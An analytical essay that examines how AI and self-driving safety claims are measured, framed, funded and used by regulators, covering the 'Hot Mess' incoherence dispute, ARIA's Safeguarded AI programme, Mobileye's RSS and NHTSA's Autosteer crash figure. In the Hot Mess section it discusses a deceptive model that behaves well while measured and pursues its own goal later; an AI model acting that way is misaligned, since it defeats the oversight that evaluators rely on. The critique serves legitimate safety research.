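Wang and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for knowledge, models that did well on AgentHarm tended to do well on a separate test of manipulative prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so a claim limited to that kind of harm has some support. Correlations from small samples can be misleading, though. In the first seven models, there appeared to be a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge (−0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was close to zero (0.02).

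### A dispute over an abstract

In other cases, the measurement is sound and the argument is about what it means. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, ICLR 2026) asks how very capable models will fail. Its first two authors were in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The classic fear is that a powerful AI will consistently pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. The alternative is that it will be a "hot mess", whose mistakes serve no goal.

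The team asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The paper then defines "incoherence" as variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. Every answer is off by 3 in both cases.

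The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, programming problems, and written questions about topics such as being switched off. The abstract makes three main points, and the results support them to very different degrees.

| In the abstract | In the results |
|---|---|
| The longer models reason or act, the more incoherent their failures are | This held for all the tasks and leading models they measured |
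| "In several settings", larger and more capable models are more incoherent | Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more so on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy. Incoherence also rose with size in a toy task, and with perceived intelligence in an opinion survey |
| Future AIs are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal" | The authors infer this from the other results. The closest test was the written questions |

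*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, disputed the second and third points. RobertM argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on model size. The bigger objection was to the word "incoherence". Suppose a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, and a better version reduces these to 0.01 and 0.09. The better model's answers vary much less and its total error is 95% lower, so in everyday English it is far more coherent, but its "incoherence" has risen from 50% to 90%. A commenter compared the term to the misleading names that McDermott had criticised 50 years earlier.

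RobertM also objected that the paper leaves out deceptive models. A model that behaved well during tests in order to pursue its own goal later would show none of the consistent errors that the measure is meant to detect. Another critic questioned the finding about long reasoning. Hägele's team had compared long and short attempts at the same question to rule out the explanation that hard questions take longer. The critic argued that on some questions, a long chain of reasoning might be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the finding would reflect the questions rather than the models.

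One of the researchers replied under the critique that some of the writing "overstates some of the implications to alignment". Hägele and colleagues then renamed their measure "error-incoherence" and revised the accompanying blog post. In the post, they now describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent", and call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures where they had written "evidence". The paper's revised abstract uses the new name but keeps the second and third points.

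Another author apologised for the blog post but defended the paper, arguing that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings it highlights, and that trends in small systems have often predicted the behaviour of large ones. The two settings were the opinion survey and the toy task, in which small models learned to copy a program that searches for the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. The author answered the objection about deception by saying that a deceptive model would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, which the measure would count as bias. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but the measure would miss the deception if the model behaved well for as long as anyone was measuring.

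The critics have the better case on the abstract. Even RobertM thinks the team could have honestly reported that incoherence rises with task length. But a science quiz gives a model little reason to pursue a hidden goal, so random mistakes on one are weak evidence about whether the model has such a goal. Hägele and colleagues also write in their discussion that consistent errors could come to dominate if developers train a model for the wrong goal. This appears in the abstract only as a reason for more research on badly chosen training goals.

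### What outside checks have found

The dispute was about interpretation and required no new experiments. Retesting can undermine a claim more severely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) covers nine defences from that year's ICLR conference, which were meant to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers. Seven relied on an effect that made them look more secure than they were. Some safeguards for language models have also failed later tests.

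The most consequential claims are now in company reports rather than research papers, and outsiders have begun to check these too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented". Its May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

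In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, and gave a worse estimate for one category of chemical and biological risk.

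According to the same post, the company was less sure than before about the risk from automated research, because its models now score near the top of its best task-based tests. Tests like that can no longer show whether a newer model is more dangerous than the last one.

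## Does safety framing bring citations and funding?

Researchers would have a reason to call untested work "safe" if the word brought them citations or grants. No published study seems to have isolated its effect on either. The closest evidence comes from studies in other sciences that checked whether papers and proposals with more promotional words did better. These studies can suggest how large an effect might be, but they can't show that "safe" has one.

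### Citations and reviewers

Researchers can keep citing a finding after others have failed to replicate it. In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021), Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked at experiments that were published in leading psychology, economics and general science journals and later repeated by other teams. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. The gap didn't change after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations of a failed finding mentioned the failure.

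The failures did not necessarily cause the extra citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and interesting results also attract citations. For safety claims, the 12% is more worrying, because if AI researchers behave the same way, readers who find a refuted claim in a later paper will usually not learn that it was refuted.

Citation counts in AI are also a poor guide to what people believe. Anyone who compares a new planner with SafeLantern has to cite it, even if they think the name is unjustified.

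Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, collected 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers and their peer reviews. They used a language model to identify the sentences in each introduction that advertised the paper's contribution, then measured what share of the introduction these took up. They also estimated how novel each paper was by checking whether its reference list combined journals that authors rarely cite together.

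Yang and Zhang then split the papers into three equal groups by novelty. In the most novel third, papers with more promotion got more favorable comments on their novelty. In the other two thirds there was no detectable relationship, and the coefficient for the least novel third was slightly positive. These results don't support their conclusion that heavy promotion "backfires" for less novel papers.

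Even the positive result is weak, since promotion and all the other factors in the model together explain only about 1% of the differences in reviewers' scores. The scoring method may also have created part of the effect. Yang and Zhang gave each reviewer's sentence about novelty two points if it contained praise, one if it was neutral and minus one if it was critical, then added up the points. Three neutral sentences therefore scored higher than one sentence of praise, so an introduction that dwells on novelty might raise the score just by getting reviewers to discuss it.

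The journal had accepted every paper in the sample, so the study can't show whether promotion helps a paper get accepted. Yang and Zhang also didn't track the papers' citations.

### How 37.7 becomes 46%

Grant proposals are a better source of data because funders keep the ones they reject. Sensational words have become more common in NeurIPS abstracts, and if similar words help proposals get funded, researchers have a motive to keep adding them.

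Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, studied 13,520 proposals that scientists sent to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, between 2015 and 2022. The foundation funded 16.8% of them. Peng and colleagues calculated the share of each proposal's words that were on a list of 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary". They then tested whether that share was associated with the funding decision, adjusting for factors including the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants, age and gender.

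Their model works with the odds of funding, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Its coefficient for promotional words is 37.7. That looks enormous, but it applies to the share written as a fraction, so it describes a jump from no promotional words to a text made up of nothing else. One percentage point is 0.01, and it multiplies the odds by

e^(37.7 × 0.01) = e^0.377 ≈ 1.46.

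The odds of funding are therefore 46% higher, but the chance of funding rises by less than that. For a typical proposal, in which 1% of the words are promotional, the model predicts a 14.8% chance, or odds of 0.174. Multiplying those odds by 1.46 gives about 0.253, which is a 20% chance.

Peng and colleagues also say the one-point increase nearly doubles the chance, from 11% to 21%. By their own coefficient, that gain takes an increase of about two points, which is roughly the difference between a proposal with no promotional words and one with twice the usual share.

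Raising the share of promotional words by one percentage point is a large change. The average proposal to the foundation has 2,859 words, about 29 of which would be promotional at the typical rate, so an extra percentage point means adding about 29 more.

The result held up fairly well in 3,210 proposals from one American university to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation (NSF). The coefficient there was 29.5, or 34% higher odds per point.

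Few of the 139 promotional words are closely related to safety. The list includes "safer", "robust" and "deployable", but not "safe", "safety", "secure", "reliable" or "trustworthy". In the title phrase "Safe and Deployable Autonomous Driving", only "deployable" counts as promotional. Peng and colleagues report no separate result for "safer". If it were average for the list, using it once in a 2,859-word proposal would be associated with about 1.3% higher odds of funding, or a 15.0% chance instead of 14.8%.

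Adding "safe" to the list wouldn't fix this, because the word is often purely technical, as in "a safe following distance". Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, found the same problem with words about novelty. They took 11 novelty adjectives from an earlier list of promotional words and judged about 50 uses of each in NIH grant abstracts. "Unparalleled" was promotional every time, but "novel" in only 18 of 49 cases.

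### Did the words inform reviewers or sway them?

Peng and colleagues think that promotional words help scientists communicate new ideas. As evidence, they found that proposals with more of these words also scored higher on novelty, again measured by unusual combinations in the reference list. Funded proposals with more promotional words also led to papers in more highly cited journals. The journals' average impact factor, which measures how often their articles are cited, was 6.9 for proposals with 1% promotional words and as high as 8.6 for those with 2%.

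The other reading is that confident language sways reviewers whether or not the idea deserves it. The first reading is harder to accept because Peng found that more novel proposals didn't win more grants, as they should have if promotional words helped by revealing novelty. Yang and Zhang also found a correlation of only 0.02 between a paper's novelty and its share of promotional words, so a reviewer who used the words to guess at novelty in their sample would do hardly better than chance.

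The journal result doesn't settle the matter either. Impact factors measure journals rather than individual papers, and someone who can persuade a foundation to fund a project can probably persuade an editor to publish a paper.

To explore how promotional words might help proposals win funding, Peng and colleagues replaced them with neutral synonyms and had a program rate how positive the text sounded. When they replaced every promotional word, around nine in ten of the US proposals scored as less positive. This is weak evidence of how reviewers would react, because none of them read the altered proposals. Some replacements also changed the meaning, as when "a revolutionary innovation" became "a different innovation". When the team put both promotional words and the positivity score into one model, the words still predicted funding but the score did not. If the words won grants by making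 a proposal sound more positive, the score would probably keep some predictive power, although it may be too crude to show this.

Another explanation is that good scientists with good projects may write more confidently. The model adjusts for an applicant's record but not for the quality of the project. Peng and colleagues call for direct causal tests, and until someone runs one, the 46% shouldn't be taken as what an applicant would gain by adding words.

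### What one safety programme promised

The Safeguarded AI programme helps show what a funder expected for its money, which word counts can't do. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to it.

Its first director, Dalrymple (2024), was responding in *Safeguarded AI* to a weakness in current testing. Evaluators and red teams can try only a finite number of inputs, so a clean result gives little assurance about what the model will do next. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the chance of harm that would hold under all plausible operating conditions.

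The proposed method was a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the setting where another AI would work, such as an electricity grid. The experts would also define harm precisely and set a limit on it. In one example, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. An AI would then search for a proof that the system stays within the limit, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. The system would go into use only if the proof passed.

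A few months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presented this as one of a family of approaches. The preprint has 17 authors, including the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the paper, a system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It is a position paper, so it supports the approach with argument, and its examples are outlines. For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would have to cover other road users, the weather and the preferences of the people involved.

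The term "guaranteed safe" suggests more than its definition requires. The guarantee is relative to the world model, and the definition also allows a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes reliable only with enough computing power. Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about suggestive definitions applies here too, since a policymaker who hears the term is unlikely to realize that the guarantee depends on the model being right.

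Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how much the model matters. Suppose the system provably meets its specification in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then over *n* steps, the chance that the real system meets its specification is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a controller makes one decision per second and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the safety guarantee falls to 37% after 10,000 steps, or less than three hours. A 99% guarantee for a year would require an error chance of about 1 in 3 billion per step. These are worst-case figures, because many errors in a model would do no harm. But a proof that the AI is safe in the model can't supply the missing evidence that the model is accurate.

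### The argument over world models

This became the main objection. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather work directly on what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argued that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely soon. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the preprint, calls these the two most substantive critiques on record.

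The preprint had already answered a similar objection in three ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weaker guarantee. An AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. And every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which are at least explicit in a world model.

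The last answer is the best, because people can test an assumption once someone has written it down. The second is weaker, because a guarantee has to cover every route, while a dangerous plan only has to work once, along a route the AI has chosen. People may also be unable to inspect an AI's own picture of the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and intelligibility may sometimes conflict. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, which weakens the part of Dickson's case that concerns the effort of proving things. It weakens Hatfield-Dodds's objection much less, since that objection would stand even if proofs took no effort.

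### What happened to the tests

Dalrymple deserves credit for setting tests that the programme could fail, since most of the driving and language-model papers discussed earlier contained no commitment as demanding.

| What Dalrymple set out to show in 2024 | Test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and safety specifications, and a program can check proofs about them | A working tool | In development, with a larger budget |
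| An AI controller with proven safety limits can outperform controllers without them | A comparison in simulation | ARIA cancelled this part before choosing a team |
| Organisations will use such systems | A system that an organisation keeps running in practice | ARIA dropped the planned second round of grants and turned to cybersecurity |

ARIA released the money in stages. It offered £14.2 million to the teams building the software and its interface, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*. Nine teams won early grants to explore applications. One announcement of these grants, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), had the safety framing in its headline when the teams had only just won the money.

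ARIA never gave out the largest single award, £18 million for machine learning. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the funded team was supposed to develop. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than it had at the start, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they agreed to stop.

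The application grants changed course next. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. On its programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency now says that progress has falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can serve both helpful and harmful ends.)

ARIA said publicly that one of its hypotheses, about what companies would release, was false, which is unusual for a funder. The central safety claim of 2024, that a gatekeeper makes an AI system safer than ordinary safeguards do, is still untested, for reasons that have little to do with whether it's true. ARIA cancelled or redirected the two parts of the programme that were meant to help test it.

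Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the preprint, has since become director. The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, moves the £18 million to the software tools and drops Dalrymple's larger aim of persuading the world to use powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027, and Ammann will consider it a success if it produces useful tools and "credible proof points" on systems that matter.

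The new work is narrower and easier to test. ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects on whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a blog post from ARIA's side, gives some reason for optimism. It describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very common compression program, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

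The requirements have also become stricter. The current call for proposals on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page requires machine-checked proofs with clearly stated assumptions. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system they verify. This is a better test than a proof alone, because an attacker can exploit a false assumption. In the earlier example of one car following another, a red team would have tried worn tyres. An American programme also combined proofs with red teams about a decade ago, and according to Ammann, its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

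The first application grants have so far produced groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. As of early December 2026, ARIA reports no gatekeeper in use and no measured reduction in harm on its programme page. If the security projects succeed, they will show that AI can help make software harder to break into, which would be valuable but is a different claim from the one in the preprint's title.

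### A call with a stricter entry rule

In its 2023 call for research on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the NSF required applicants to specify and quantify the safety guarantees of the whole system, and to support them with a mathematical proof or with analysis backed by experiments. The NSF accepted that proving safety for every possible input might be impossible, and suggested instead establishing guarantees on systematically generated data from realistic but pessimistic conditions.

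The NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary tasks. A team with a more accurate object detector couldn't qualify just because accurate detectors prevent crashes. The rule addressed a problem that Ren and colleagues called safetywashing in a study published a year later. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA, by contrast, required the AI systems to perform better as well as more safely, on the grounds that nobody would otherwise adopt them. Both rules make sense, since the NSF was paying for basic research and ARIA wanted a product that people would use.

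### Why the money doesn't settle the question

Safeguarded AI doesn't show that safety framing brings in money. ARIA published the programme's thesis before the "guaranteed safe" preprint appeared, so the preprint can't have brought in the £59 million. The budget was also still £59 million after the programme had changed its main promise. And because the agency had chosen mathematics for safe AI as a theme, all applicants had to present their work as relevant to safety. That leaves no applicants with a different framing to compare them with, and the same is true of the NSF call.

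Comparing many programmes would raise the same problem. When governments set aside money for AI safety, safety proposals will win more grants even if the word "safety" doesn't influence reviewers.

A topic's growing popularity can also raise citations to its papers. Suppose 100 papers on a topic come out this year and 300 next year, and each of next year's papers cites ten of this year's. This year's papers will average 30 citations each, compared with ten if the topic had stayed at 100 papers a year. Safety's share of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted grew more than tenfold in five years, so safety papers could have gained citations even if their wording had no effect.

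Famous authors also make the effect of safety framing hard to isolate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, for example, would have attracted readers under almost any title. Researchers can adjust for an author's earlier citations, as Peng and colleagues did, but not for everything that makes an author well known. They would also need to analyze different kinds of paper separately, because many safety papers introduce benchmarks, and people cite a benchmark whenever they use it.

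### An experiment that could isolate the effect

The cleanest solution is to give reviewers the same research with different framing, chosen at random. The invented planner from earlier could appear in four versions, all with the same results:

| Version | Name and opening | Extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Lantern"; opens with the planning problem | None |
| Safety | "SafeLantern"; opens with road deaths | None |
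| Other benefit | "SwiftLantern"; opens with the cost of traffic jams | None |
| Safety with disclosure | "SafeLantern"; opens with road deaths | "We have not tested it in closed loop." |

Each reviewer would see only one version of any abstract, score it, and say whether to fund the next stage. Because the versions would be assigned at random, if the safety version did better than the plain one, the framing would have caused the difference. The traffic-jam version would show whether safety does better than another worthy cause. The disclosure version may be the most useful, because it would show whether reviewers mind that a safety claim is untested when they are told.

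The experiment would need dozens of abstracts, on both driving and language models, so that the result didn't depend on one planner. It would also need many reviewers. Suppose reviewers would fund 15% of plain abstracts and 20% of safety ones, a gap about as large as the one that went with an extra percentage point of promotional words in Peng's data. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions needed on each version is about

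7.85 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 900.

Testing four versions would take 3,600 decisions, or 360 reviewers reading ten abstracts each. It would actually take somewhat more, because decisions by the same reviewer, or about the same abstract, aren't independent. Asking for scores instead of yes-or-no answers would take fewer reviewers, because scores carry more information.

Reviewers may be more generous, or less careful, when no money is at stake. To address this, a funder could run the experiment inside a real competition. With the applicants' consent, it could send two versions of each summary to different members of an extra panel whose scores wouldn't affect the awards. It would tell the panel about the experiment afterwards.

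The effect of safety framing on citations is hard to test by experiment, because a published paper can have only one title at a time. Researchers posting new preprints could agree to let a coin toss choose between two accurate titles, one of which mentions safety. The study would take several years and need a large sample, because a few papers collect most of the citations.

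## Do untested safety claims reach regulators?

Funders seldom publish what persuaded them, but regulators issue notices, investigation reports and legal texts, so outsiders can trace how officials use a safety claim. Officials may only cite the claim, which shows that they have heard of it. They may believe it and repeat it as fact, as NHTSA officials did with the 94% figure. Or they may act on it, so that a rule, an approval or a closed investigation would have turned out differently without it. Citations are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that a claim changed a decision, because officials don't always record what influenced them.

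### A guarantee with blanks to fill in

One of the best-known safety claims about self-driving cars comes from a preprint by three researchers at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company that belonged to Intel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that nobody could prove such cars safe by counting miles. They wanted a death rate of one per billion hours, a thousand times lower than their estimate for human drivers. At 30 mph, a fleet would need about 30 billion miles to show this, and would have to start again after any change to its planning software. (Their human death rate is about three times the one Kalra and Paddock used, but the lower rate would only make the test longer.)

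Their alternative was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five "common sense" rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at speed *v*, and the one in front brakes at rate *a*, the hardest braking that the model allows for. It stops after *v*²/2*a*. The rear car takes a time *t* to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at rate *c* until then. It covers *vt* + ½*ct*² in that time and reaches a speed of *v* + *ct*. Then it brakes at rate *b* and travels another (*v* + *ct*)²/2*b*. The gap at the start has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

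*vt* + ½*ct*² + (*v* + *ct*)²/2*b* − *v*²/2*a*.

For example, two cars might be travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the front car may brake at 8. If the rear car always brakes at 4 or more, the gap must be 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If it always brakes at 6 or more, the third term, which is its braking distance, falls to 36.75 and a gap of 22 metres is enough.

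The guarantee fails if the braking assumption is wrong, as in the earlier example of worn tyres. A car that keeps a 22-metre gap but can only brake at 4 m/s² will hit the stopped car in front at about 44 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that regulators should set the model's values, because cautious values make the guarantee more reliable but make the car drive more defensively. If the model allowed for unlimited braking by the car in front, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the safe following distance would grow from 22 metres to 47.

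They also rejected the claim that a self-driving car would never be in a crash, since other drivers can always run into it. They claimed instead that no crashes would happen if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly, which they called "utopia". The follow-up preprint *Vision Zero* (2019) includes this condition in its text but not in its title, which refers to "a Provable Method for Eliminating Roadway Accidents".

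### Checking the proof and the road

Later researchers mostly checked the mathematics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye wrote its equations precisely but not its rules, so nobody could work out what the rules logically implied. For *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), researchers used a theorem-proving program to confirm that a car following RSS won't hit the one in front. They then turned the verified model into code and compared it with simulated cars, so that any failure in the simulation would reveal a gap in the model.

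In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) looked instead at the physics. How hard a car can brake depends on its condition, the shape of the road and the weather. On a 10% downhill slope, for example, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 metre per second squared, and the required gap grows from 22 metres to almost 26. Koopman and colleagues concluded that a car that allows for the worst case may become far too cautious, and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety. Intel supported the work and employed Weast, so the company helped to publish the limits of its own guarantee.

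The reference list of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) includes studies in which other teams applied RSS to typical situations that lead to crashes, or fitted its values to recordings of ordinary drivers. None of these studies compares crashes on real roads between cars that follow RSS and similar cars that don't.

### From the preprint to a standard

Weast later led a working group at IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. Intel brought RSS to the group as a "starting point", according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. About 30 organisations took part, each with one vote, and they also drew on other early research. IEEE published the resulting standard, IEEE 2846, on 22 April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). By June, Weast had stepped down and a Waymo employee was acting chair.

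The standard does not include the guarantee. It lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. In a January 2022 overview, IEEE (2022) explains that a car following another must assume some upper limit on how hard the car in front will brake, but gives the limit as a symbol rather than a number. The standard also sets no pass mark for any situation. It does not cover errors in the car's perception or predictions, and the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, states that it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios".

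The missing numbers matter a great deal. The group's review of earlier research found pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 metres per second on a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 for a runner. Somebody standing five metres from the car's path would take over three seconds to reach it at the average crossing speed, but 0.4 seconds at the runner's speed. A car that allowed for the runner's speed could hardly drive through a town.

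In the same overview, the group claimed that only IEEE 2846 "provides a framework for acceptable risk", but the standard leaves it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The group found two assumptions of this kind in existing regulation. A United Nations rule on lane-keeping systems counts any braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. A German rule lets developers assume that cars ahead will brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Using 10 instead of 8 in the earlier example adds 5 metres to both distances. Mobileye had asked regulators to set values like these, but the group presented them as precedents for its approach, not as results of RSS.

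Intel and the working group tried to interest officials. In slides for a talk at NIST, the US standards agency, Intel offered RSS as a "performance benchmark for regulators". The group presented its standard to NHTSA, officials in China and a UN body, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*.

In December 2020, before the standard was finished, NHTSA published *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, a notice seeking public comment on how to judge the safety of automated driving. The notice describes RSS alongside other private proposals, including one from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Officials mostly attributed the claims about RSS to the company, with phrases like "Mobileye also claims". But in one sentence they wrote, without attribution, that RSS includes rules of driving "in a way that minimizes the chance of causing a crash". Nobody had measured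 whether it does. The sentence may be a loose paraphrase of what the designers intended, but a reader could easily take it for the agency's own finding.

NHTSA didn't act on the claim. It thought any performance standard would be premature, since there were no mature systems and no meaningful road data. The regulator therefore cited an untested claim about RSS and, in one sentence, perhaps partly accepted it. RSS had more effect on the standard, where it influenced which questions developers must answer.

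### The 40% figure for Autosteer

The regulator, NHTSA, itself made the safety claim about Tesla's Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when the car, running on the company's Autopilot system, hit a lorry crossing the highway. NHTSA opened an investigation in June and closed it on 19 January 2017. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), states that the crash rate of Tesla's cars "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

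The investigators used data from Tesla to count crashes in which an airbag went off. They compared all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, as they noted in a footnote. They did not publish the number of crashes or the number of miles.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017. NHTSA promised a response by mid-April, but none came, and the firm sued in June. NHTSA did not tell the firm until July that it had refused the request, saying that releasing the data was likely to harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm received the data on 27 November 2018, 677 days after the original report, and published its findings the following February in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

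NHTSA counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterward. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. NHTSA's arithmetic was correct, but the mileage totals were a problem because the data didn't include the exact mileage at installation for most of the cars.

| What the data included | Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before | Crashes after | Miles counted after |
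|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| One reading some time before and one some time after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only a reading some time after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| No reading around installation; NHTSA assumed the car came with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

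The other 135 cars make little difference. For the cars in the third row, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before Autosteer was installed but none of the miles they had driven by then. Leaving out those miles inflates the earlier crash rate, which makes Autosteer look better.

NHTSA left out the roughly 59 million miles that the cars in the second row drove between the two readings. The overall crash rate fell by 51% if they drove all of those miles after installation, but rose by 17% if they drove them all before. The third row adds an unknown number of miles. The data therefore can't show whether the rate fell.

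Quality Control Systems Corp. also found that the crash rate for the 5,714 cars with complete mileage data rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. That figure is uncertain too, because it covers only 13% of the cars and 96 crashes. A rough 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 4% to 143%. The firm doubted the data because, in its statistical model, cars that had driven further were less likely to have crashed. Its analysis refuted NHTSA's support for the 40% figure but didn't show that Autosteer causes crashes.

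Some press reports of the correction also contained errors. Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report* gives 14,791 as the number of cars whose mileage NHTSA used, but that is the number of cars in the last row of the table. NHTSA counted some miles before Autosteer installation for 14,639 cars, and some miles after it for most of the fleet.

Even complete mileage data wouldn't have isolated the effect of Autosteer. Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, so some of the miles driven before Autosteer also lacked those features. NHTSA could have used the same models without Autopilot as a comparison group, but it only asked Tesla about cars that had it. A separate study of insurance records found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, and no significant change in injury claims.

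Better data could be simple. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, found that monthly or even yearly mileage for each vehicle is enough for certain types of safety analysis, and that gaps of several months do little harm. The gaps in Tesla's data did so much harm because they fell across the one date that mattered, the date of installation.

### Who relied on the 40%

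NHTSA's investigators presumably believed the 40% figure in January 2017, since they stated it as a finding. Fortune (2017) reported the same day that the agency's data supported Elon Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives, and Musk quoted the finding on Twitter. In March 2018, after another fatal crash, Tesla said the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%, although the figure came from Tesla's own data.

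NHTSA later backed away from its calculation. In May 2018, it said that it "did not assess" how effective Autosteer was and called the calculation a "cursory comparison", according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2018). The agency said it had made the comparison to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which might have justified further investigation.

Sources disagree on whether NHTSA acted on the 40% figure. A writer at The Drive argued that the finding "eliminated any momentum toward regulatory action". The closing report gives less support for that, as its conclusion doesn't mention the figure. NHTSA closed the case because it had found no defect, and because emergency braking systems of the time weren't designed for vehicles crossing the road. It added that closing the case didn't rule out a defect. A source in Insurance Journal (2019) thought the agency was simply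 overworked and that its rough calculation "took on greater significance than anyone intended".

That milder reading fits the documents better. A written conclusion can't show what officials were thinking, though, and a 40% fall in crashes would have made the case easier to close. The record shows that the agency published a badly supported claim and that Tesla used it, but not that the claim decided the investigation.

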